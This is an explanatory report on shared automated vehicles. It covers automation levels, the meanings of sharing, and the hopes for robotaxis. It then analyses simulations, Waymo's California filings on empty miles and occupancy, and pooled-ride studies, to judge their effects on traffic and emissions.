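# Shared automated vehicles: their effects on commuting, emissions, affordability and road safety

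## What shared automated vehicles are and what is expected of them

A shared automated vehicle (SAV) is a car, van or shuttle that drives itself and serves many people instead of belonging to one household. The form now in service is the robotaxi, which riders order through a phone app. It arrives with nobody in the driver's seat and goes on to the next request after the trip. Robotaxis run commercially in many American and Chinese cities. Waymo, the largest US operator, had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and Baidu's Apollo Go serves more than ten in China. Robotaxis almost always carry one party at a time, either a lone rider or a few people who set out together.

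Engineers, companies and planners have hoped that these vehicles would make commuting easier, lower emissions, make travel cheaper and open to more people, and reduce crashes. People formed these hopes before the service existed, and they had different vehicles in mind. Some pictured their own car driving them to work, while others pictured a fleet of small shuttles shared by strangers. Some of the disagreement about SAVs comes from that difference, so the terms should be used carefully.

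### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale for driving automation in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The examples below come from SAE's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
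| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human, with warnings or momentary help | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human, with help in steering or in speed | Lane centring, or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, with help in steering and speed together | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control at once |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, until it asks the human to take over | Traffic jam chauffeur |
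| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | The same taxi without the limits |

The automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change levels during a trip. It describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

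Level 2 causes most of the confusion. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, so a passenger may think it drives itself. But the person behind the wheel must supervise it the whole time, and SAE's chart counts that person as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also describes the Level 2 driver as "fully responsible". Because it needs a supervisor, a Level 2 car cannot pick people up on its own or free its driver to do other things on the way to work. Driver assistance may prevent crashes, but it cannot deliver most of what people hope for from SAVs.

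An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions, which means Level 4 or 5 automation. Level 3 doesn't qualify because a human has to stay ready to take over. *Shared Automated Vehicles* (Stocker and Shaheen, 2017), a review for the International Transport Forum, uses "AV" more broadly for vehicles with any automation that assists or replaces human control, but distinguishes Level 4 and above when discussing services with no human supervisor.

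A private AV is an AV that one household owns or leases. Americans cannot yet buy one because, according to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States still needs the driver's full attention at all times. Nearly all direct experience of Level 4 travel therefore comes from robotaxi fleets. Private AVs are the obvious comparison for these fleets, but researchers have to imagine or imitate them.

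### Three meanings of "shared"

People can share a vehicle by using it in turn, by riding in it together, or by owning it jointly. Connected Automated Driving's *Shared mobility*, an entry in a European glossary, calls use in turn sequential sharing and a trip that people from different households take together concurrent sharing. A plainer term for concurrent sharing is a pooled ride, in which parties who do not know each other share the vehicle for part of the way. Joint ownership concerns who pays for the vehicle. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses "fractional ownership" when several people sublease or subscribe to a vehicle that a third party owns.

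These arrangements affect streets differently. When people take turns using a car, a city may need fewer cars and parking spaces, but each trip still puts a car on the road. Pooling raises the number of people in each moving car. Joint ownership splits the cost of a car but doesn't determine how many people ride in it.

A robotaxi carrying one passenger is shared only in that different people use it one after another. During the trip it takes up as much road as a private car with one person in it, and it also has to drive to the pick-up.

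The label "shared" is a poor guide to how full a vehicle is. When a family of four rides in its own AV, the car is not shared in any of the three senses, because one household owns it and the four count as a single party. Yet it carries four people, while the robotaxi carries one.

Passengers share a pooled shuttle both by using it one after another and by riding together. Stocker and Shaheen describe an early example, the electric EZ10 from the French company EasyMile, which held up to 12 passengers and traveled below 25 miles per hour. In its pilots at the time, a person monitored it. A shuttle makes pooling possible, but a trip with only one passenger, such as late at night, is not pooled and is like a ride in a large robotaxi.

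A private AV that its owner rents out during working hours is hard to classify. Tesla proposed this in 2016 as the "Tesla Network", in which owners would put their cars on a common network and earn fares when they did not need them. Stocker and Shaheen count it among the possible SAV businesses, with individuals owning the cars and a company running the network. It seems best to classify the car by its use at the time, as a private AV during the owner's morning commute and a robotaxi while it is rented out. Its robotaxi rides are pooled only if two separate parties are in the car at once.

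Stocker and Shaheen conclude from cases like this that once no one has to drive, hiring a taxi and borrowing a car-share vehicle become much alike, because in both cases a car arrives and takes the customer away. Services still differ in who owns the vehicles and who controls the network's bookings, routes, prices and service area.

### Counting the travel

Vehicle miles travelled (VMT) is the total distance that vehicles drive, with or without anyone inside. A passenger-mile is one person carried one mile. Empty miles, also called deadheading, are the miles a vehicle drives with no passenger, either while waiting for a request or on the way to a pick-up. Occupancy is the average number of passengers aboard while the vehicle is carrying anyone, so empty miles do not lower it.

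If a robotaxi drives two miles empty to collect a couple and then takes them four miles to a restaurant, it adds six vehicle miles travelled (VMT) and provides eight passenger-miles at an occupancy of two. If the couple had driven their own car from the same place, they would have travelled the same eight passenger-miles with four VMT.

The adoption rate is the share of trips, miles or vehicles that AVs account for, and it means little unless one knows which. Robin Chase, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Zipcar, writes in *Will a World of Driverless Cars Be Heaven or Hell?* (2014) that personal cars are parked 95 percent of the time. If robotaxis made up 1 percent of cars and were moving for 40 percent of the day at the same average speed, they would drive about 7.5 percent of all vehicle miles. If half of the robotaxis' miles were empty, they would account for only about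 4 percent of the miles driven with someone inside.

### The four expectations

Google made its self-driving car project public in October 2010, when the cars had covered 140,000 miles, always with a backup driver behind the wheel. The project's leader, Sebastian Thrun, wrote on the company's blog that the goal was to "help prevent traffic accidents, free up people's time and reduce carbon emissions", as quoted in Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010). These aims cover three of the four effects considered in this report, all but affordability. Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) includes more of the quotation, in which Thrun adds that this would happen "by fundamentally changing car use". At least for emissions, the saving was to come from people using cars differently, which software alone does not bring about. On the day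 of the announcement, a writer at The Next Web (2010) doubted that removing the driver would encourage anyone to share a car, since people like having a car of their own for the space it gives them.

The fourth expectation came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in a 2015 company filing that he hoped to make transport "far more affordable and accessible" (Fortune, 2015).

Smith and Wansley, two law professors, write in the introduction to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that one potential advantage of automated driving is that passengers could use their time more productively than drivers do. Some proponents, including Cox in *Driverless Cars and the City*, also expect faster trips and less congestion.

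Stocker and Shaheen suggest that shared automated vehicles could cut emissions by matching vehicle size to the number of passengers. In 2012, 76 percent of American commute trips had one person in the car. A fleet could send a one- or two-seat vehicle for such trips, whereas a household buys one car for every purpose. Pooling would also cut emissions by carrying the same number of travellers in fewer vehicles.

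Fares are expected to fall mostly because there is no driver to pay. Stocker and Shaheen expected the price per mile of a transport service to fall far enough to compete with the personal car. They also suggested that automation might reach the public through fleets first, because experts then estimated that Level 4 equipment would add 10,000 to 50,000 dollars to the cost of each vehicle. Few households would pay that much, but a busy taxi might earn it back. Lower fares could widen access, and so could removing the need to drive. NHTSA suggests that automation could help older people and people with disabilities live independently and reach jobs and education.

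In *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a 2018 web page, NHTSA based the technology's potential to save lives on its claim that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. Stocker and Shaheen cite a similar federal figure of 93 percent and a lower one, 78 percent, from New York's motor vehicle department. They reason that crashes could fall by as much as 80 to 90 percent if AVs removed every human cause. This estimate makes two strong assumptions, that the software makes no mistakes of its own and that crashes involving human error would not have happened without it.

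Ron Kilcoyne, who ran the public transport agency in Eugene, Oregon, was an early sceptic. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the VMT Problem*, Kilcoyne (2015) complained that the excitement about AVs mostly ignored their effect on vehicle miles travelled (VMT). Safety and congestion "resonate with people while VMT doesn't", Kilcoyne wrote, yet cutting the distance driven per person is essential to dealing with climate change. AVs could still be safe or pleasant, but people take pleasant trips more often, so making travel more pleasant could make it harder to cut the distance driven.

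Another objection concerned road space. Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities* (2014) grants that AVs would use road space more efficiently than private cars, but argues that they would still use it far less efficiently than a good rapid transit network. The number of people who fit along a street depends on geometry, which better software doesn't change.

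Chase had compared a hopeful and a gloomy version a few months earlier. In the "hell" version, every household owns an AV and sends it on errands. It goes home empty to park for free, or circles the block for fifteen minutes while its owner buys a present. In the "heaven" version, a six-seat vehicle arrives within two minutes, perhaps with other people already in it, for about the price of a bus fare. Chase thought the outcome would depend on whether AVs cost enough that their owners had to keep them busy, and on whether governments charged a fee per mile for cars with no human inside. Chase also considered it essential to share trips as well as cars. Cox, whose article is subtitled "Sharing Cars, Not Rides", expects large gains in safety and mobility but doubts that trips will be shared.

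The debate has changed little since. Smith and Wansley write that the industry promises to save lives and provide convenient, affordable mobility, while critics foresee more congestion, weaker public transport and constant surveillance. Smith and Wansley themselves think the result depends on how governments regulate the service.

### Where the evidence comes from

When Stocker and Shaheen reviewed the field in 2017, they found no fully automated shared service operating anywhere, so most studies added SAVs to an existing model of how people travel. In a typical simulation, the researcher starts from a record or estimate of the trips people make in a city, replaces some or all of the cars with an SAV fleet, sets rules for waiting and pooling, and counts the resulting vehicles and miles. Simulation is the only way to examine a city in which everybody uses SAVs, but the results depend heavily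 on the researcher's assumptions, above all on whether people keep making the same trips once travel gets easier.

Surveys study that behaviour directly by asking people what they would ride in, with whom and at what fare. Most respondents had never used the vehicle they were asked about, and people may not do what they say they would. In experiments, researchers change something real for a small group and record the response, for instance by lending a household a chauffeur for a week to stand in for a private AV. This shows how people actually behave, but the groups are small and a week is too short for anyone to move house or sell a car.

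The newest kind of evidence is the operating record. Robotaxi companies in California report their rides, miles and collisions to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used these filings to calculate that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles there between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent a quarter earlier. The filings show what a real service does better than any survey or simulation can, but they have gaps. The commission redacts the number of trips in each neighbourhood, and it counts any contact as a collision, however minor, so its totals are not comparable with crash statistics from police reports. Hubbard also could not tell from the data why the empty share had risen. The fleet may have outgrown demand, cars may have been preparing for new territory, or an interruption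 to freeway service may have left them badly placed. The record also covers a service that still provides a small share of any city's trips, at today's fares, to people who have chosen to try it.

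## Fleet size and miles driven empty

People who expect shared vehicles to reduce traffic usually start from how little private cars are used. Gurumurthy, Kockelman and Loeb, in *Sharing Vehicles & Sharing Rides in Real Time*, put the average use of a personal vehicle at about one hour a day, much as Chase had. The argument is that other people could use the car during the 23 hours it sits idle, so one shared car could replace several private ones, and a city could make the same trips with fewer cars and therefore less traffic.

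A shared fleet has to be large enough for rush hour, when many commuters need cars at once. *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2014) cites national travel survey data showing that only about a tenth of American household cars are on the move even at the busiest moment of an average day. There is therefore a lot of room for sharing, even at peak times.

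Having fewer cars does not by itself reduce traffic, because parked cars hardly add to it. Suppose ten neighbours each drive alone for ten miles a day in their own cars, for a total of 100 miles. If a single SAV drives them one at a time instead, it covers the same 100 miles with passengers, plus the empty miles between one neighbour's drop-off and the next one's pick-up. The number of cars falls by 90 percent, but the total distance driven rises.

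Fagnant and Kockelman mention two ways a smaller fleet could still reduce the miles driven. Drivers looking for parking make up an average of 30 percent of city-centre traffic, according to an estimate they cite from the parking researcher Donald Shoup, whereas an SAV can drop off its passenger and leave. Members of North American car-sharing clubs also cut their driving by 27 percent, and about a quarter of them sold a car. Neither finding fully applies to SAVs. An SAV avoids looking for parking only if it has another request or an easy place to wait, and club members have to walk to the car, while SAV customers don't. Fagnant and Kockelman thought SAVs might be more convenient than club cars, and so more heavily used.

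### How the early simulations worked

Fagnant and Kockelman, at the University of Texas at Austin, built one of the first models detailed enough to estimate the extra driving. Their agent-based simulation tracks every traveller and every vehicle separately, in five-minute steps. The simulated city measures ten miles by ten, is loosely patterned on Austin, and is divided into 1,600 zones, each a quarter of a mile across.

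At the start of each step, the program draws the number of people setting out from each zone at random around an expected rate. This rate ranges from 30 trips a day in a central zone to 9 at the outer corners, and it follows the national pattern of departures through the day. The program gives every trip a length between 1 and 15 miles and a destination. Before noon, the destinations tend to be towards the centre.

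The program then assigns each traveller a free SAV in the same zone, if there is one. If not, it searches one zone further out, and continues outward up to five minutes' drive away. Anyone still without a car goes to the front of the queue for the next step.

The last stage of each step is repositioning, when SAVs that have not yet moved may drive empty to places where the program predicts more requests than cars. The coarsest of four rules compares blocks two miles across and shifts cars from a block with a surplus into neighbouring blocks with a shortage. The finest moves a car to an adjacent zone when three or more would otherwise be in the same zone.

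To size the fleet, Fagnant and Kockelman ran their simulation 20 times, adding a car whenever someone had waited ten minutes. The runs averaged 1,688 cars, and they then simulated 100 days with a fleet of that size. It carried about 60,550 trips a day, some 3.5 percent of the area's total, at 36 trips per car and an average wait of 18 seconds. At national rates of travel and car ownership, about 20,000 drivers with nearly as many cars would make that many trips. In their results, each shared automated vehicle therefore replaced nearly twelve cars, though they give the figure as around eleven in the abstract.

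The SAVs drove 332,900 miles a day, of which 32,060 were empty. The empty miles added 10.7 percent to the distance people travelled in them. Each SAV drove nearly 200 miles a day, whereas the private cars needed for the same trips would have averaged about 15. Just after 5 p.m., 97 percent of the SAVs were carrying someone. Those people would have put the same number of private cars on the road, so the smaller fleet did not reduce traffic when congestion matters most.

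The replacement ratio is also less certain than it looks. Fagnant and Kockelman got it by dividing trips by the average driver's daily trips, as though 20,000 people had switched all their driving to SAVs. If 200,000 people each made a tenth of their trips by SAV, the same fleet would be needed, but hardly anyone would have sold a car. The model also leaves out trips over 15 miles, which a household might keep a car for. Fagnant and Kockelman estimated that an SAV would replace only eight or nine cars if rush hours were as sharp as Seattle's.

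Later simulations found the same pattern with different numbers. Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal (2015), in *Operations of Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for Austin, Texas, Market*, simulated a fleet on Austin's real road network and found that each shared car replaced about nine others, while total distance driven rose by 8 percent. In their review, Gurumurthy and colleagues report ratios of ten to one for Zurich and Berlin, where total driving time rose by up to 17 percent, but only three to one for Singapore. They suspect that the ratios differ partly because some studies cover a downtown and others a whole region. The added distance shrinks only when the fleet pools its riders, and in some simulations with pooling, total distance falls.

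### Vehicle miles per passenger-mile

Two quantities settle how much driving a fleet needs to move people a given distance. One is its occupancy, and the other is its empty share, the fraction of all its miles that it drives with no passenger. If a fleet drives some total of vehicle miles (VMT), the part with somebody aboard is VMT × (1 − empty share). Multiplying that by the occupancy gives the passenger-miles. Turned round, this becomes:

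**VMT = passenger-miles / (occupancy × (1 − empty share))**

For one passenger-mile, the right-hand side is 1 divided by the product in the brackets. A car with only its driver has an occupancy of 1 and an empty share of zero, so it travels one vehicle mile per passenger-mile. A private car carrying 1.5 people travels 1/1.5, or about 0.67, vehicle miles per passenger-mile.

The empty share is easy to confuse with the added distance that the simulations report. The empty share is a percentage of all the distance the fleet drives, including empty miles, while the added distance is a percentage of the passengers' distance alone. Fagnant and Kockelman's fleet added 10.7 percent to its passengers' distance, an empty share of 9.6 percent. The two are nearly the same at low values, but an empty share of 44 percent means 79 percent more driving than the passengers' trips required.

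### Waymo's miles in California

The figure for Waymo's cars is also roughly 44 percent. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) added up 29 months of data from the quarterly reports that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission, covering the start of full-time commercial service in August 2023 through December 2025. Redactions cover much of the public versions, but the monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles remain visible.

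The commission (CPUC) has companies sort those miles into three periods. Period 1 covers the miles since the last trip when the car has no passenger and is not on its way to a pick-up. Period 2 starts when the car accepts a request and ends at the pick-up, and Period 3 runs from the pick-up to the drop-off. Abdelhalim counts Periods 1 and 2 as deadheading.

Over the 29 months, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips, carried 19.3 million passengers and drove 86.3 million miles, and all three totals grew by about 15 percent a month. In the first month, only 36 percent of the miles had a passenger aboard. The share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57 percent in mid-2025. For the whole period it was 53.6 percent. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. By the end of 2025, a car waited about 18 minutes between passenger trips, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over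 the whole period.

Abdelhalim found that as the fleet grew, the share of miles driven to pick-ups fell slowly but steadily, probably because a bigger fleet with more riders spreads its cars more evenly. Period 1 miles, which cars drive with no request to answer, fluctuated without any trend. The data site Platform Aeronaut tabulates monthly figures from the same filings. Between December 2023 and December 2025, monthly trips multiplied by 17. The average drive to a pick-up shortened from 1.1 miles to 0.8, but Period 1 miles per trip rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Total empty miles per trip were 2.9 in both months, so nearly all of the fall from 5.1 had happened in the service's first four months. The passenger share kept rising because rides lengthened from 2.7 miles to 3.8.

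Other analyses of the filings agree. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley found that 44 percent of miles were empty between January 2024 and September 2025, two-thirds of them driven while cars waited for a request, according to Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* reports that the empty share fell from 51.5 percent to 44.3 percent over the same period. This agreement rules out arithmetic errors but little else, because all the analyses use one company's reports. Waymo has had to correct some of those reports, including 2022 trip records that left out some members of the public who rode as guests of employees.

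The passenger share held at 58 to 59 percent from March to June 2026, then dropped in the summer quarter that Hubbard analysed.

Abdelhalim also found that the number of passengers per trip stayed around 1.4. Putting 1.4 and 44 percent into the formula gives 1 / (1.4 × 0.56), or about 1.28 vehicle miles for each passenger-mile. A Waymo car in California therefore drives more miles per passenger-mile than a person driving alone, and nearly twice as many as a private car with 1.5 people in it.

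With 44 percent of their miles driven empty, the cars would need to average 1.79 (1 / 0.56) passengers when occupied to carry as many people per mile driven as a lone driver, and 2.68 to match a private car with 1.5 people. If the average stayed at 1.4 passengers, Waymo would match the lone driver once its empty share fell below 29 percent, but it could not match the car with 1.5 people even with no empty miles.

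The figure of 1.4 is an average over trips, but the formula needs an average over miles, and the two differ if groups tend to take short rides and solo passengers long ones. The average over miles can be calculated from the filings because Waymo also reports passenger-miles, which Our World in Data (2025) describes as weighting each stretch of a ride by the number of people in the car. Dividing the 2025 passenger-miles by the Period 3 miles gives an occupancy of 1.32. With that year's empty share of 45 percent, the formula gives 1.38 vehicle miles per passenger-mile.

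| | Occupancy | Empty share | Vehicle miles per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone driver | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Private car carrying 1.5 people | 1.5 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Fagnant and Kockelman's simulated fleet, if it carried 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.6% | 0.74 |
| Waymo in California, average over trips | 1.4 | 44% | 1.28 |
| Waymo in California in 2025, average over miles | 1.32 | 45% | 1.38 |
| Zoox in California, June 2026, average over trips | 1.2 | 56.7% | 1.92 |

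Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ran only about 13,000 trips that month, so its row reflects its small fleet more than its long-run performance.

In April 2026 the reported number of passengers per Waymo trip jumped from 1.26 to 1.56 in a single month and stayed there, while the number of trips barely changed. Riders do not usually change their habits that fast, so a change in how Waymo counts them seems more likely, though the published tables include no explanation. If the new figures are accurate, the ratio falls to about 1.12 for June, still higher than for a person driving alone.

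Comparing a robotaxi with a lone driver favors the robotaxi when it carries a group, because people who would otherwise have driven themselves would have shared their own car too. The robotaxi then drives 1.79 times as far as their car would have, whether it carries one person or four. The comparison also disadvantages the robotaxi, because a private car has no empty miles by definition, since somebody must drive it. A parent who takes a child to a swimming lesson and goes home alone makes the return trip only because the car needed a driver. That trip is as useless as a robotaxi's empty miles, but the formula counts it as travel.

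### Human-driven ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft drivers also drive many miles without passengers. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40 percent of their miles, and Ars Technica gives about 40. The figure is lower in New York. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by the advocacy group Open Plans and Hunter College's Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program, compares the city's app-based cars, which drive 0.49 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, with Waymo's cars in California, which drive 0.71. Those empty miles make up 33 and 42 percent of all miles driven. To carry the same passengers the same distance, the robotaxis would drive 14.8 percent more miles in total. Some of that gap is probably due to New York being a far denser market than any in California, and would shrink if Waymo operated there.

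A centrally controlled fleet should drive fewer empty miles than thousands of drivers who each guess where the next fare will be. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026) that industry insiders had assured him "deadheading would fall to very low levels". Waymo also has a financial reason to reduce deadheading, because it owns its cars and pays for every empty mile, whereas Uber leaves that cost to its drivers.

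Abdelhalim attributes the disappointing result to where the cars start. Robotaxis have to spread out across the service area from depots, while human drivers start the day from homes scattered around the city. A larger fleet puts cars closer to riders but also leaves more cars driving around empty, which Abdelhalim thinks "cancels some of those benefits".

In 2014, researchers at MIT forecast that ride-hailing would reduce car ownership and traffic. Two of them later withdrew the forecast after evidence that ride-hailing had increased traffic, partly because cheap rides led people to take trips they would not otherwise have made. They expected robotaxis to increase traffic too.

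### What moves the empty share

Denser demand reduces empty driving. When Fagnant and Kockelman doubled the number of trips in their simulated city, the added distance fell from 10.7 to 7.3 percent, because the next passenger was usually nearer. When they cut the trips to a quarter, it rose to 13.8 percent. Their base case was already busier than any area Waymo serves. In December 2025 Waymo made about 41,000 trips a day in all of California, spread over parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, while the simulated fleet made about 50 percent more within 100 square miles. Waymo has also expanded into suburbs and onto freeways, so its trips per square mile have not grown as fast as its total trips. But low demand can't explain the whole gap between empty shares of 10 and 44 percent, since the simulated city's empty share was only 12 percent even with a quarter of the trips.

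Much of the rest depends on what the cars do between rides. In Fagnant and Kockelman's model, cars could park in any zone for any length of time and refuel on the spot in ten minutes, and there were no depots. Cars in a real fleet have to drive somewhere to charge, be cleaned and wait, and they may not find a free space.

One-way flows, however, increase empty driving. In the morning most people travel towards the centre, so cars collect there while the next commuters wait in the suburbs. A private car stays at the office until its owner goes home, but an SAV has to drive back out empty to pick up a second fare in the same rush hour. If the flow ran entirely one way, every mile with a passenger would require an empty mile afterwards, giving an empty share of 50 percent and a break-even occupancy of 2.

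A fleet large enough for the evening peak has spare cars in the late morning, which the operator must either park or keep moving. A smaller fleet would have fewer spare cars, but waits lengthen quickly. In the simulation, less than half a percent of travellers waited five minutes or more with 1,688 cars, compared with 11.8 percent with 1,400. Without repositioning empty cars, the added distance was only 4.9 percent, less than half the base case, but the average wait rose from 18 seconds to 41 and the number of five-minute waits grew almost tenfold. An operator competing for customers will tend to accept more empty miles to shorten waits.

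Parking between rides would reduce Period 1 driving, which made up 70 percent of Waymo's empty miles in California in 2025. Without any Period 1 driving, the service would have needed about 0.95 vehicle miles per passenger-mile instead of 1.38, slightly fewer than a lone driver. Models differ on how much of this saving is achievable. A Waymo representative writes in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine found a cut of more than 60 percent in empty miles when cars could wait at the kerb. Applied to the 2025 filings, a 60 percent cut would bring Waymo to 1.01, level with a lone driver. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* (2024), which models human-driven ride-hailing in Austin, reports a 25 percent cut in dense areas, with waits 18 percent longer. A 25 percent cut would leave Waymo at 1.23.

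The smaller figure seems safer to rely on. *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (Streetsblog San Francisco, 2026) points out that Waymo commissioned and paid for the Berkeley and Irvine work, and the saving in any such model depends on how much the cars would otherwise have driven around empty. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) cites the New York report's finding that Waymo's cars in California already spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked, so the filings already include part of the saving from parking.

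New York has less room for robotaxis to park. The same report estimates that each 1 percent drop in parked time increases empty driving by 1.5 percent, and that robotaxis able to park only 25 percent of the time would drive roughly 62,000 more miles a day in the city. Waymo replied that its cars would make up only a fraction of the city's for-hire fleet, but agreed that parking was the difficulty.

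Robotaxis may already park in empty kerb spaces under the ordinary rules and fees. Waymo wants cities to also create a permit for waiting cars, much as they do for taxi stands. Fagnant and Kockelman expected each SAV to make almost eleven parking spaces unnecessary, but a fleet that waits at the kerb uses some of that space, mostly in busy districts where the next request is likely.

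## Pooled rides between strangers

To match a private car carrying 1.5 people, Waymo's cars would have to carry more passengers, not just drive fewer empty miles. Friends and families already ride together, so the additional passengers would have to be strangers. Most forecasts in which SAVs reduce traffic assume that many riders will accept sharing a car with strangers.

Uber and Lyft also tried pooling strangers' rides, using human drivers. *Case—Calyber*, a business-school teaching case, quotes Uber's Travis Kalanick on seeing many people request nearly the same trip at the same time and wondering how to combine two trips into one. The companies' pooled services, UberPool and Lyft Line, charged less to riders willing to share. Lyft's John Zimmer claimed they would save enough vehicle miles to bring about the "end of traffic".

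### How matching works

Each ride request includes a pick-up point, a destination and a time. The operator sets limits on how long a rider may wait and how much longer the ride may take than a direct one. A program then looks for requests that one car could serve together within those limits.

Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, analyzed about 150 million taxi trips in Manhattan in 2011. They drew each trip as a point and linked two points if one taxi could serve both trips without delaying either rider beyond a set limit. The rides had to overlap, so serving one passenger after another did not count.

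A trip may be linked to several others but can be paired with only one, so the program has to choose the pairs. It can maximize either the number of shared trips or the travel time saved, and these sometimes require different pairs. With a limit of five minutes' delay and every request known in advance, the best pairing saved 40 percent of the time taxis spent carrying passengers. A service that could pair only trips starting within a minute of each other saved 32 percent. Pooling did not change the time taxis spent empty, which was about a quarter of their working time, so the savings in total driving time were nearer 30 and 24 percent.

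Real services also have to redirect cars that already have passengers. *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (Samaranayake, Alonso Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that does this for up to ten passengers per vehicle. The algorithm lists the combinations of requests each vehicle could serve, makes a quick first assignment and improves it for as long as time allows. It then sends idle vehicles towards busy areas.

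MIT CSAIL's *Study: carpooling apps could reduce taxi traffic 75%* describes a program that matches riders, tested on about 3 million New York taxi rides. The test found that 3,000 four-passenger cars could serve 98 percent of the demand with an average wait of 2.7 minutes, while the city had nearly 14,000 taxis. The headline's 75 percent refers to the number of taxis, and the miles they drive may not fall as much. The result also depends on taxi riders accepting whatever companions the program assigns them.

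### When a shared trip saves miles

Suppose Rosa is riding ten miles along a main road. Ted is waiting half a mile up a side street that meets the road two miles into her route, and he is going to a building on the main road one mile before her destination. Separate cars would drive 10 miles for Rosa and 7.5 for Ted, or 17.5 in total. One car carrying both would drive 11, because picking up Ted adds a mile. Pooling saves 6.5 miles, or 37 percent, and makes Rosa's ride 10 percent longer.

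If Ted is only going to a shop half a mile along the main road from the side street, his own trip is one mile. Fetching him still adds a mile, so pooling saves no driving and Rosa arrives later. If he is going a mile further up the side street, the car has to drive 1.5 miles up and 1.5 back to save a one-mile trip, so pooling adds two miles.

A pooled trip therefore saves miles only when the detour is shorter than the separate car trip it replaces. It also avoids the second car's empty drive to the pick-up, which averages 0.8 miles for Waymo. Both savings assume that Ted would otherwise have gone by car. If he would have taken the bus, Rosa's ten miles would have been the only car travel, and even the best of these pooled trips adds a mile to that.

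### Why density matters

The chance of finding a good partner rises with the number of trips nearby. Tachet, Sagarra and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling Law of Urban Ride Sharing*, derived a simple rule for it. If a rider will accept a delay Δ and cars move at speed v, a partner has to be within roughly the distance vΔ, which gives a neighbourhood with an area of about (vΔ)². In a city of area A with λ trips an hour, that neighbourhood produces λ(vΔ)²/A trips an hour. Multiplying by the delay gives the number of possible partners who appear in time:

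**L = λv²Δ³ / A**

Tachet and colleagues used more than 156 million taxi trips in New York, San Francisco, Singapore and Vienna to calculate the share of trips that could be pooled with another. The four cities' curves nearly coincided when plotted against L, a quantity that combines trip density, traffic speed and the delay riders accept. For Berlin, assuming an average traffic speed of 19 kilometres an hour and a five-minute delay, their formula based on L predicts that 17 percent of trips could be pooled at 0.5 trips per square kilometre per hour, 60 percent at 2.5 and 94 percent at 8.5.

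Because the delay is cubed, riders who accept only two and a half minutes instead of five need eight times as many trips around them for the same chance of a match. Only trips by people willing to share count, so if one rider in five opts in, the city needs five times the total demand. Manhattan's taxis, at 344 trips per square kilometre per hour, could lose most of their riders to solo service and still match the rest. The Vienna data had fewer than one trip per square kilometre per hour. A high match rate also does not show how many miles each match saves.

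### Lisbon with and without pooling

The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) uses a travel survey to recreate about 1.2 million trips on a weekday in Lisbon, then simulates replacing every car and bus trip with SAVs. It compares a fleet that pools riders in cars with two, five or eight seats with a fleet that carries one person at a time on the same trips.

People walked or cycled trips under a kilometre, and in some scenarios took the underground where it suited their journey. The pooling rules limited waits to five minutes and detours to 20 percent of the direct ride's time and distance, up to ten minutes and two kilometres.

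| Scenario | Cars needed, as a share of today's | Car-kilometres, whole day | Car-kilometres, morning peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with underground | 10% | +6% | +9% |
| One rider at a time, with underground | 17% | +44% | +55% |
| Pooled, no underground | 13% | +22% | +25% |
| One rider at a time, no underground | 23% | +89% | +103% |
| Half pooled SAVs, half private cars, with underground | 78% | +30% | +36% |
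| Half one-rider SAVs, half private cars, with underground | 82% | +51% | +56% |

With the underground running, the pooled fleet drove 26 percent less than the one-rider fleet. It still drove 6 percent more than Lisbon's cars do, partly because it also carried the former bus passengers, who accounted for about 30 percent of its distance. That comparison leaves out the buses the fleet replaced. The International Transport Forum puts buses at 13 percent of vehicle-kilometres in the city, and if that holds for the whole day, total traffic fell by about 7 percent.

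The one-rider results are probably worse than a real robotaxi fleet's would be, because the model treated every traveller as a separate trip. A couple going to dinner would take two cars in the model but can share one Waymo in practice.

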